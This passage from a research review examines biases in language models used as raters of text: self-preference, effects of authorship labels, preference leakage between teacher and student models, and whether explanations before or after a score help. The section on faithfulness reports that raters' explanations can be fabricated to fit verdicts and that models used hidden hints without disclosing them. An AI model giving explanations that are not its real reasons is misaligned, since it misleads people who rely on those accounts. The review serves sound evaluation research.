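In fiction, the link between familiarity and preference can reverse. In the psychological depth study, the rater nearly always chose the less familiar story.

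Chae and colleagues also argue against familiarity as the cause of self-preference. In their blind experiment, models showed no clear preference for their own constraint sets, which should have been familiar to them. But familiarity in the sense of low perplexity depends on wording, which was the same for every model, so the experiment provides little evidence about familiar prose.

### Length, familiarity and recognition compared

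Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested several explanations on the same data. Twelve models from five families produced answers and then checked all the answers against lists of yes/no criteria. For two of the three benchmarks, one on following instructions such as "no commas" and one on programming, software could determine the correct verdict. For the third, on medical conversations, the reference verdict was a majority vote of five models.

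The measure uses only criteria that an answer fails:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the rater passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

GPT-5 marked as passed 38 percent of the programming tests that its own code had failed (128 of 337), compared with 1.9 percent of those that unrelated models' code had failed. The first rate is about 20 times the second, and a ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference. Some of this difference is because GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in most groups of similarly difficult answers.

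OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B had a ratio of 6.0 for its own code and 9.0 for code by GPT-5, another OpenAI model. Self-recognition can't easily explain why a rater would favour a related model over itself, unless it mistakes that model's work for its own. GPT-5's subtler errors probably also contribute to the higher ratio.

To test the three explanations, Pombal and colleagues recalculated the ratio for answers of different lengths, for answers of similar perplexity, and for answers that the rater did or didn't recognise as its own:

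| Answers included | Instructions | Medical | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter of the rater's own | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter of the rater's own | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |
| Most familiar quarter of all answers | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Own answers that the rater recognised | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Own answers that it didn't recognise | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The length rows cover all 12 raters, and the others cover the nine open models.

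Answer length made a large difference in programming, a small one in medicine and none in instruction following. Longer answers are harder to check, which gives a rater more chances to make mistakes in their favour.

If familiarity, as measured by perplexity, fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be 1 when the rater's answers and other models' answers are equally familiar. In programming it was 1.48 (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), so something else must be involved. On the other two benchmarks, little or no self-preference remained. The comparison is rough, because a rater's own answers are probably the most familiar ones even within the most familiar quarter, and too few of them fell in the other quarters to give reliable figures. It is still unclear how much of self-preference familiarity explains.

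Dividing the answers by whether the raters recognised them as their own showed a clearer difference, especially in programming. This fits the finding by Panickssery and colleagues but has the same weakness, because a rater that judges a program correct may be more likely both to pass it and to identify it as its own. A better test would use other models' answers that the rater wrongly identifies as its own. If attributing an answer to itself makes a rater treat it more favourably, those answers should get higher ratings too. The medical result also suggests that recognition alone is not enough to cause self-preference, since the ratio was 1.01 even for answers that the raters recognised.

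Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparison than when raters checked answers against criteria or scored them one at a time. They suggest that a rater can identify its own answer more easily when it sees another beside it. This is plausible, but pairwise comparison magnifies many kinds of difference, so the result doesn't show that recognition is the cause.

### Labels that say who wrote the text

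Researchers can directly test how a rater's beliefs about authorship affect its judgments by changing the label and leaving the text alone. Panickssery and colleagues did this with summaries of news articles from two collections, putting correct or swapped names on the summaries. On one collection, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The labels had no clear effect on the other collection, or for Llama 2.

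In their second, much more systematic experiment, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of constraint sets for each of the ten raters that the rater had scored nearly equally in the blind experiment. One set in each pair was the rater's own choice and the other was another model's. Their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other, and their scores on each criterion were within one point.

The rater then scored each set alone, once with a label calling it "your own selection" and once with a label attributing it to "another language model". The labels named no particular model, so a developer's reputation couldn't affect the scores. With 400 pairs, four combinations of label and true source, and three repetitions, this came to 4,800 ratings. The average scores out of 7 were:

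| Who chose the set | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The rater | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the average score by 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. The label's effect was smallest for coherence (0.29 points) and largest for dimensionality (0.57), which concerns how the constraints give each other meaning. The researchers had picked sets that each rater scored equally, so the nearly equal scores in the two rows aren't separate evidence against self-preference.

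Compared with the blind scores, the label "your own selection" raised scores by an average of 0.15 points across the ten raters, and "another language model" lowered them by 0.28. About two thirds of the gap between the two labels therefore came from marking down other models' supposed work. But Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for sets labelled as its own and left the others nearly unchanged, GPT-5.5's only change was to lower its scores for sets labelled as another model's, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels.

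Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written and another model had restyled. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Pure favouritism would have raised all the scores, so the raters may instead have been applying a general impression of their own ideas that was favourable on most criteria.

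Neither version labeled any text as written by a person, so it's unclear whether text attributed to "another language model" loses points because its author is a different model from the rater or because its author is a model at all.

### When the label says "human"

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested how labeling literary prose as human or AI writing affects judgments of it. Raymond Queneau's 1947 book *Exercises in Style* tells the same story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two versions better matched the style. The versions had either no labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

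In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote all 30 exercises, and each of the 14 compared every model's versions with Queneau's. This gave a 14 × 14 matrix of raters and generators and 17,596 verdicts. The table shows how often raters chose the model's version, in percent:

| Raters | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, GPT-4's texts | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 |
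| 13 models, GPT-4's texts | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 |
| 14 models, all 14 models' texts | 54.5 | 39.9 | 65.7 |

Swapping the correct labels made people 13.7 points more likely to choose GPT-4's version and the models 34.3 points more likely to do so. All 13 models reacted more strongly than people did on average. The original labels also named a famous author, but the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" had a similar effect on the models, as did labels that contrasted "an award-winning AI" with "a human".

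The models' choices differed with the label even in an exercise with an objective rule, which forbids the letter "e". Wright's version never uses the letter, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs with correct labels and in 23 of 36 when the label said a human had written it. People chose it less often when it was labelled as human, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31 with correct labels, though these numbers are small.

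The models also gave brief reasons after each choice, and these often changed with the labels. With correct labels, they praised the phonetic spelling in Wright's Cockney exercise for its authenticity. With the labels swapped, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same text "nearly incomprehensible". Across the second experiment, raters changed which text they chose in 32.5 percent of 5,846 matched pairs of verdicts. When they discussed rule-following under both sets of labels, they changed which text they favored on that criterion in about 30 percent of cases. For clarity, the figure was only 9 percent, perhaps because Queneau's experiments are plainly harder to read.

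This result helps to explain why Llama-3.3-70B gave model-written stories higher scores than human ones in the study by Tutone and colleagues, where it saw no labels. Llama was also one of the 13 raters here, all of which preferred texts labelled as human-written. It therefore probably favoured the model-written stories because of how they were written, rather than because it had worked out that a machine wrote them.

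### Shared training

Developers often train a new model (the student) on text written by a stronger one (the teacher). *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether teachers favour their own students when rating. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three teachers then compared the students' answers to general chat questions.

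Their measure compares a teacher's verdict on its own student with the average verdict of the two teachers involved. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60 percent against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40 percent. The average is 50, so GPT-4o's figure is 20 percent above it. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 60 against an average of 50, so the preference leakage score is 20 percent. The actual scores were:

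| Teachers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but every high score involves Gemini. The measure can't show which of two teachers is biased, because both halves are calculated from the same disagreement between them. Gemini may be the only one with a strong bias, or GPT-4o and Llama may rate writing so similarly that they favour each other's students as much as their own.

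The bias weakened as the raters became less closely related to the teachers. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6 to 8.9 percent when the raters were other models from the teachers' series, and to 2.8 percent when they were older related models. The score was only 5.2 percent when a student learned from the teacher's choices between two answers instead of from the teacher's own text, so the student seems to pick up the bias mainly by imitating the teacher's writing.

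When asked to identify text by their own student, the teacher models were right between 30 and 53 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The students' texts did have distinctive features, since a small classifier identified which of three students had written a text 82.4 percent of the time. This is the clearest evidence that a rater can favour a related model's writing for its features without recognising where it came from.

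Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style while keeping the content. The score fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8 to 14.6 percent for Llama and Gemini. The rewriting probably also made the two students' answers more alike, which would reduce any disagreement between raters, so style may not explain the whole drop.

Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and usually higher on more open ones, including those on writing. This is worrying for fiction, where style is a larger part of what the rater sees. Developers rarely disclose which models' text they trained on, so a researcher who chooses a rater from another company can't be sure it is unrelated to the generator.

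Models can also share a character, meaning the values and dispositions that developers deliberately train into them. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different characters rate the same stories. The scores changed with the rater's character, but raters only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Raters were also no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own family.

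Garg's result suggests that a model's character affects its ratings more by making it prefer certain qualities in writing than by making it favor models like itself. For example, two raters with little self-preference can still disagree about a story because one gives higher scores for warmth and the other for restraint. Replacing one rater with the other could then change a ranking of stories.

### What blind rating removes

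A blind prompt, which leaves out the author's name, removes the effect of labels. It takes no extra work, and the experiments with story constraints and Queneau's exercises show that the effect can be large. But leaving out the name isn't always enough. When a model revises its own work, its draft may appear in the conversation as something it wrote earlier, which identifies the author as clearly as a label would. Chae and colleagues warn that this set-up could distort the scores.

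Blind rating doesn't remove bias that comes from the text itself. Even without names, a rater can recognise its own phrasing, prefer familiar wording or favour the style it passed on to a student model. The medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues fit this explanation, since hiding the names made almost no difference to how highly models ranked their own answers.

Rewriting the texts in a neutral style can remove some of the remaining bias. Losing the original style may be acceptable for medical answers or research proposals, but in a story, style is much of what the rater is supposed to judge.

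## Experiments on explaining before or after the score

Many rating prompts ask for reasons as well as a score. In explain-then-rate, the rater writes its analysis before its score, while in rate-then-explain it gives the score first and then justifies it. Changing the order takes one line of the prompt, so it would be an easy improvement if it worked. An early experiment found that asking for reasons in either order brought a model's scores closer to people's. Several later experiments found that writing the analysis first makes little difference or does harm, especially when the rater is a small model.

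### What the order can change

A language model writes from left to right, and its probabilities for the next token depend only on the prompt and on what it has already written. In explain-then-rate, the score therefore depends on the analysis:

P(analysis | prompt, text), then P(score | prompt, text, analysis)

In rate-then-explain, the explanation depends on the score:

P(score | prompt, text), then P(explanation | prompt, text, score)

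An explanation written after the score can't have influenced it, so the score is the same whether or not the model goes on to explain.

Writing an analysis first can make the score better informed. Suppose a character sells her car in the first scene of a story and drives it in the last. A rater that has written this down is more likely to take off a point for it. But mistakes in the analysis also affect the score. If the rater missed the sentence in which she buys the car back, it will criticize an error that isn't there, and the score will then depend on that criticism. This is known as anchoring. For a rater that always follows its own analysis, writing it first helps only if the analysis reaches the right conclusion more often than an immediate score would, which may well not be the case for a weak rater.

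### GPT-3.5 on summaries and conversations

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, compared explaining before the score, explaining after it, and giving only a score. GPT-3.5 rated texts from two collections that have human scores, the news summaries in SummEval and the conversational replies in Topical-Chat. It scored each text 20 times on each quality, and the researchers used the average.

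They kept the task description and the rubric the same and tried four ways of asking for the score. "Score only" asked for a number and nothing else, as G-Eval had done. "Free answer" asked a question such as "How coherent is the sample?" and set no limits on the reply. The other two asked for a score followed by an explanation, or an analysis followed by a score. The table gives the correlation with human scores (Pearson's version, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks):

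| Quality | Score only | Free answer | Rate-then-explain | Explain-then-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Replies: naturalness | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Replies: coherence | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
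| Replies: engagingness | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Replies: use of the supplied facts | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Both kinds of explanation beat the bare score on all eight qualities, though for some of them only slightly. Explain-then-rate did better than rate-then-explain on seven of the eight, the exception being the relevance of summaries. Chiang and Lee did not consider either order significantly better. They advised researchers to ask for an explanation in one order or the other, or to collect scores in both orders and average them. (They also published Kendall's tau, but for the conversations its values are identical for the two orders to three decimals, which looks like a copying error.)

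Explained scores kept their advantage over G-Eval's scores, which came without explanations, when the researchers lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 and 0.3, and when they added instructions telling the model to act as a human annotator or as a harmless and honest assistant. The correlations for G-Eval's scores fell considerably at the lowest temperature and with the added instructions, while those for the explained scores mostly stayed about the same.

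The steps that the model writes beforehand for G-Eval's prompt helped much less. They raised the correlation for the coherence of summaries from 0.34 to 0.45 but lowered it for fluency from 0.36 to 0.32, and on the conversations they either barely changed the correlations or lowered them. Chiang and Lee point out that such steps often just reword the rubric. If the gain in explain-then-rate comes from what the model writes, it must come from remarks about the particular text.

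### Why a promised explanation might help

In the rate-then-explain condition, the average correlation over the eight qualities rises to 0.52, from 0.39 for a bare score. This is puzzling, because the model writes the score before the explanation and so can't use the explanation to choose the score. Chiang and Lee guess that a model that has to explain its score will pick one that is easy to explain, and that a score close to people's is easier to explain. This could happen, because the score can depend on anything in the prompt, including the request for an explanation.

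When GPT-3.5 could answer the question freely, it usually replied with a single number, as it did when told to give only a score, yet the average correlation was 0.49. About three quarters of the gain therefore came without any request for an explanation. The full question may have been clearer than a label followed by a blank, or the words "score only" may have lowered the correlation.

Compared with the free answer, promising an explanation raised the correlation for four qualities and lowered it for the other four. The gains were larger than the losses, mainly because relevance rose from 0.32 to 0.51, so the promise may have some effect. But most of its apparent effect seems to come from comparing it with a poor baseline prompt. The evidence for explain-then-rate is stronger, since it beat the free answer on seven of the eight qualities.

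The experiment is also old, and the one model it used is far weaker than current ones. Chiang and Lee warned that the results might not carry over to other tasks.

### How an analysis narrows the scores

Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025, in the same study that compared the expected score with the most likely score. They had four raters score responses with and without a brief explanation first, on a scale of 1 to 9. The table shows how often the better response got the higher score on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of responses with a known preference, in percent, with a tie counted as half right:

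| Rater | Expected score, explanation first | Expected score, no explanation | Most likely score, explanation first | Most likely score, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 62.7 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 66.0 |

Dropping the explanation improved the expected score by an average of 6.5 points and the most likely score by only 1.4. Wang and colleagues attribute this to what they call sharpening. A rater may give substantial probability to several scores before it writes anything, but after writing an analysis it gives nearly all the probability to the score that fits the analysis. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the score distribution fell from about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation to about 0.3 with one. The spread was narrower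 after an explanation for both raters they checked, in every format.

A small example shows why the spread matters. Suppose that a rater could write either a favourable analysis of a story, followed by a score of 8, or a critical one, followed by a 5. For the first story it would write the favourable analysis 60 percent of the time, and for the second story 90 percent of the time. Averaged over both analyses, the scores are

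first story: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8

second story: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7

The second story is clearly ahead. But a rater that writes only its most likely analysis will praise both stories and give each an 8, so the first story's score won't reflect the doubts about it.

A difference in sampling may help to reconcile the two studies. Wang and colleagues had each rater write a single analysis, always choosing the most likely next token. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 runs, which could each contain a different analysis, so their average could recover some of the spread of scores that a single analysis removes. Neither study tested this directly, and they also differed in models, texts and measures. If this account is right, a researcher who wants explanations first should generate several per text. Where token probabilities are available, a score without an explanation can be read from them in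 one short run.

Sharpening can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because the three small raters also lost about two points with the most likely score, which doesn't use the spread. Mistakes in their analyses may account for that. The accuracy of Llama's expected scores fell most on the reasoning questions, from 81.9 percent without an explanation to 70.2 percent with one. One would expect an analysis to help most on these questions, but a small model is also likely to get the analysis wrong.

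When the raters chose between two responses instead of scoring them, however, the small models did much better with an explanation first. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B picked the better response 75.4 percent of the time after an explanation and 33.4 percent without one, worse than guessing. Explanations lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.5 to 88.6 percent on RewardBench but raised it from 85.9 to 87.3 percent on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts in one step is too hard for a small model, so an explanation helps more than the lost spread hurts.

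### Removing the explanation from pairwise verdicts

In December 2025, a test with more and newer raters gave less clear results for pairwise comparison. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 650 questions and six answers to each. In the easy set, the answers came from models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to a very small Llama model. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they were similar in quality. Thirteen raters compared every pair of answers to a question in both orders. They did this once with an explanation before each verdict and once with the verdict alone.

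The main measure is the share of pairs on which a rater contradicted itself when the two answers swapped places. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Rater | Easy, explanation first | Easy, verdict alone | Hard, explanation first | Hard, verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
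| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |
| Average of all 13 | 14.7 | 16.6 | 41.3 | 43.6 |

On the easy pairs, ten of the 13 raters became less consistent without an explanation. On the hard pairs, seven got worse and six got better, several of them by very little. Feng and colleagues conclude that weak raters need the explanation and that the strongest can do without it or even improve. But GPT-4o-mini, which is not a strong model, improved a lot on the hard pairs, while GPT-5-Chat got slightly worse. Some of the raters, such as DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, so telling them to give only the verdict may remove the written explanation but not the thinking before it.

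A second measure gave the opposite result on the hard pairs. Feng and colleagues also had the raters score each answer separately and checked how often the higher-scoring answer was the one the rater preferred in the direct comparison. Without explanations, this agreement fell for nine of the 13 raters on the easy set but rose for nine on the hard set.

Both measures concern consistency, not agreement with people. Across the 13 raters, those that contradicted themselves less also made fewer errors on questions with known preferences (a rank correlation of 0.89). This is good evidence that more consistent models tend to be more accurate, but not that a prompt that makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

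Writing a rubric first did help. Feng and colleagues had a rater write its own rubric once for each question and then apply it to every pair of answers, and contradictions on swapped pairs fell by 16.1 percent. They argue that raters otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next, praising brevity in one comparison and detail in another. A fixed rubric prevents some of this, but a rater that writes a new explanation for each pair can still change its criteria. G-Eval's steps also come before the text, but they follow a rubric the researchers have already written, so they have less to add.

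### Verdicts first as a training signal

Of these comparisons, only the one in 2023 included a rate-then-explain prompt. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues compared all three formats: critique first, verdict only, and verdict followed by critique. They used the raters to train other models, where a small difference in the prompt could have lasting effects.

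In the main experiment, a small Qwen model wrote eight answers to each medical or scientific question. The rater checked every answer against a list of criteria, marking each criterion true or false. The weighted share of criteria that an answer met became its reward, and training made answers with higher rewards more likely. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, then graded the trained model's answers to test questions. With two models to train, two raters and four sets of test questions, there were 16 results for each format.

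Verdict-first came top or tied for the top in 12 of the 16. It did so in all eight with the weaker rater, Qwen2.5-3B, but in only four of the eight with the stronger one, gpt-oss-20B. Averaging the published test scores, which run from 0 to 1, shows the same split:

| Rater used in training | Critique first | Verdict only | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.341 | 0.349 | 0.359 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.352 | 0.350 | 0.353 |

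With the stronger rater, gpt-oss-20B, the order made practically no difference. Zhang and colleagues think that a weak rater often writes an inaccurate critique, which then anchors its verdict, and that giving the verdict first prevents this. The averages fit that explanation, since the weak rater did worst when it wrote its critique first. The order may also have made little difference for gpt-oss-20B because it is a reasoning model. If it reasoned before its output in all three formats, the order within the output would matter much less.

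The advantage of verdict-first also looks weaker in a larger model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B as both writer and rater, and verdict-first beat critique-first on three of the four tests. But it won by at most 0.009 on those three and lost by 0.035 on the fourth, so critique-first was slightly better on average.

The researchers also checked the verdicts against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Verdict-first was the most accurate format in five of eight settings. It made raters more lenient than critique-first did, so they recognised more of the criteria that an answer met but also passed more that it didn't. Because the labels came from models, a rater could be marked wrong for disagreeing with gpt-oss-120B and the other stronger models when a doctor would have agreed with the rater.

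Raters in this study answer narrow questions, such as whether a reply mentions a particular side effect. They can often do this by finding one sentence, so a critique adds little and can introduce a mistake. An analysis might help more with a question that takes more steps to answer, such as whether the ending of a story feels earned.

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) briefly report that a model's scores agreed better with their own when they asked for the score before the explanation. The prompts they had taken from earlier work asked for the explanation first. They were studying ways to make a model write about a given topic, and they needed scores for hundreds of thousands of short passages. Their rater, the open model OLMo2-32B, gave each passage 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for how well it included the topic and for how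 well it followed the instruction.

They don't report how much better, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect. With the score first, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.78 for including the topic, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. Each rating took 10 tokens instead of about 150. As in 2023, the prompts invite a brief explanation after the score, but here the 10-token output leaves no room for one.

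### Whether the reasons given are the real ones

People often read a rater's explanation to check whether its score makes sense, or to learn how to improve the text. Both uses depend on the explanation describing what produced the score. In rate-then-explain, the explanation may not do this, because the model writes it to fit a score it has already given.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (May 2026) by changing labels that should not matter. They had five small open models compare 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main experiments, one language model had written both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of the same content. Two people checked 100 of the pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The raters saw the summaries with no labels, with one labelled as written by a language model and the other by traditional summarising software, with those labels swapped,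 or with an impressive but meaningless badge.

In the simplest format, the rater gave its verdict first and then two to four sentences of explanation. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each rater chose summary 1, which carried the language model label before the swap:

| Rater | No labels | Labels | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
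| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The labels had a very large effect on the verdicts. A rater that simply favored language models over older software would have switched to summary 2 after the labels were swapped, but none of the five did. At least in this format, the presence of labels seems to have mattered more than their content.

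Tapwal and colleagues found that the raters' explanations changed substantially even when swapping the labels did not change the verdict. They put the average change at 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite. That is hard to believe as a measure of meaning, because anything above 0.5 implies that two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries point in opposite directions. A change of wording alone also isn't evidence that the reasons were made up, since a small change in a prompt can alter everything a model writes after it.

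A better test is whether the explanations moved towards the labels. Tapwal and colleagues checked automatically whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or to a description of the other label. Mistral's explanations matched the favoured label about 43 percent of the time, Llama's 25 to 35 percent, and those of the other three raters at most 10 percent. Without the same figures for explanations written with no labels, it's unclear how many of these matches would have occurred anyway. The experiment therefore shows clearly that irrelevant labels can change a small rater's verdicts and the text of its explanations, but it is only limited evidence that the explanations follow what the labels say.

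After the raters gave a verdict with swapped labels, the researchers revealed the correct labels. In the verdict-first format, the raters then changed their verdicts 76 to 85 percent of the time. Verdicts based on the quality of the summaries should not have changed when the raters learned who wrote them. The raters may have changed some verdicts because they were asked a second time, but the experiment had no condition to test for that.

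As a remedy, Tapwal and colleagues propose a strict form of explain-then-rate. The rater first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them. It can't edit the notes afterwards, and it must base its scores and verdict on them alone. With this method, the raters declared a tie in 82 to 94 percent of the pairs without labels and in about as many with them, and they changed far fewer of their verdicts (5 to 22 percent) after the correct labels appeared. The raters remained very sensitive to labels under an intermediate method that named the four criteria but still put the verdict before the explanation.

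The improvement is large, but the order may not be the only cause. The strict method also scores each criterion separately from 0 to 5 and adds up the scores, which makes ties more likely. Ties were usually correct for these pairs, and a label can change few verdicts when the rater declares so many ties. It would be useful to know how often the method declares a tie between texts that people can tell apart.

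Writing the analysis first doesn't guarantee that it contains the real reasons for the score either. A model may lean towards a score before it starts writing, then produce an analysis that supports it. Tapwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models used a hidden hint to answer questions but didn't mention it in their step-by-step reasoning.

Agreement between an explanation and a verdict is poor evidence that the explanation gives the real reasons for the verdict. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, another model checked whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict passed this check more often than critiques written before it, even though the later critiques could not have affected the verdict.

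### How much of this applies to stories

None of these experiments measured whether explaining first brings ratings of fiction closer to readers' opinions. Chiang and Lee used news summaries and conversations, Tapwal and colleagues used summaries, and Zhang and colleagues used medical and scientific answers. Wang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues used general questions and did not report results for creative writing separately. Macocco and colleagues came closest, because the instructions for their passages included "Tell a story" and "Tell a myth", but they asked whether the passages were fluent and on topic, not how good they were.

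Of the qualities rated in these data, how engaging a conversational reply is most resembles a judgement of fiction. GPT-3.5's ratings of this quality had a correlation with people's of 0.56 when it gave only a score, 0.57 when it scored first and then explained, and 0.63 when it wrote an analysis before scoring. If the same held for stories, the order of score and explanation would matter a little, but much less than the choice of rater or of readers.

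Explaining before scoring may both help more and hurt more with stories than with short replies. A story gives a rater more to notice than a reply of a sentence or two, so an analysis can add more. But a story also allows more than one reasonable reading, and a rater that writes down a single reading commits to it. When readers are split, a score that reflects several readings should predict their average better than a score based on one.

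Narrow score ranges are already a problem in fiction. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, for example, Llama-3.3-70B gave many stories full marks before writing any justification. Writing an analysis first might have led it to mention some weaknesses and use more of the scale, or it might have praised every story and still given each a 5. Running the same stories both ways, with several analyses for each story, would settle the question for that rater and take little extra work, since the human scores already exist.

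The evidence is better on whether explanations reflect the raters' actual reasons, because Haverals and Martin did use literary prose. Their raters explained their choice only after picking a version, and swapping the labels often reversed the reasons they gave. A writer can still find such comments useful, as with any reader's remarks. But revising a draft to satisfy them may not change the score, because they may have had nothing to do with it.

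## Reasoning models and trained raters on creative writing

The claim that reasoning improves raters can refer to three methods. A researcher can prompt any model to explain its verdict before giving it, as in the prompt experiments. They can use a reasoning model, which reasons first without being asked. Or they can train a reward model, a model built to score texts, to write an analysis before each verdict. Evidence that one method helps doesn't show that the others do, and most of the evidence of a benefit comes from questions that have right answers.

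### The same models with thinking on and off

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one usually means comparing two models that differ in many other ways. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, avoided this by using Alibaba's small Qwen 3 models, which can answer with or without thinking first. The models chose between pairs of answers from RewardBench, in both orders. The largest of the three, with 4 billion parameters, had these accuracies, in percent:

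| Category | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 |

The average gain was 10.5 points, using 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead gained only 4.5 points and used eight times the computation. The two smaller models also gained about 10 points on average, but the smallest stayed below 50 percent on hard chat and safety even with thinking on.

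Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter model less likely to change its verdict. Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, padded the worse one, or added irrelevant remarks, such as a claim that 90 percent of people preferred one of them. The model kept its verdict about 91 percent of the time with thinking and 85 percent without it.

However, thinking did not always beat a good rubric. On the safety questions, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 95.3 percent with a rubric and no thinking. The researchers attribute this to safety verdicts following a policy, which a rubric can spell out. Literary quality is much harder to spell out, so thinking might help more with fiction, but the study included no fiction.

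The closest test of this kind on creative work used images. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) had the same models rate the creativity of images with reasoning on and off, and found no meaningful improvement in agreement with people. The reasoning did contain relevant judgements, since ratings predicted from its text alone correlated with people's ratings at 0.53 for AI-generated images and 0.40 for hand-drawn sketches. The models could apparently make much the same judgements without writing them down.

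### LitBench and the cost of explanations

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested raters on human-written stories, using votes from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. Each test item pairs two stories written for the same prompt, and the rater has to pick the one with more upvotes.

Raw vote counts would be a poor guide, so the researchers filtered the pairs. They kept only pairs in which both stories had at least 10 upvotes and the counts differed by at least 25 percent. The winner also had to be the later story, because older stories have had more time to collect votes. Longer stories still won 65 percent of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 2,480 test pairs, with stories averaging 550 words, and another 43,827 pairs of older stories for training.

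They trained two kinds of reward model. One reads each story alone and outputs a score r. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two scores gives the probability that readers prefer story A to story B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, for example, the probability is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the voters' actual choices as probable as possible. The other kind is generative. It reads both stories and writes "A" or "B", immediately or after an explanation. The researchers trained it to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1.

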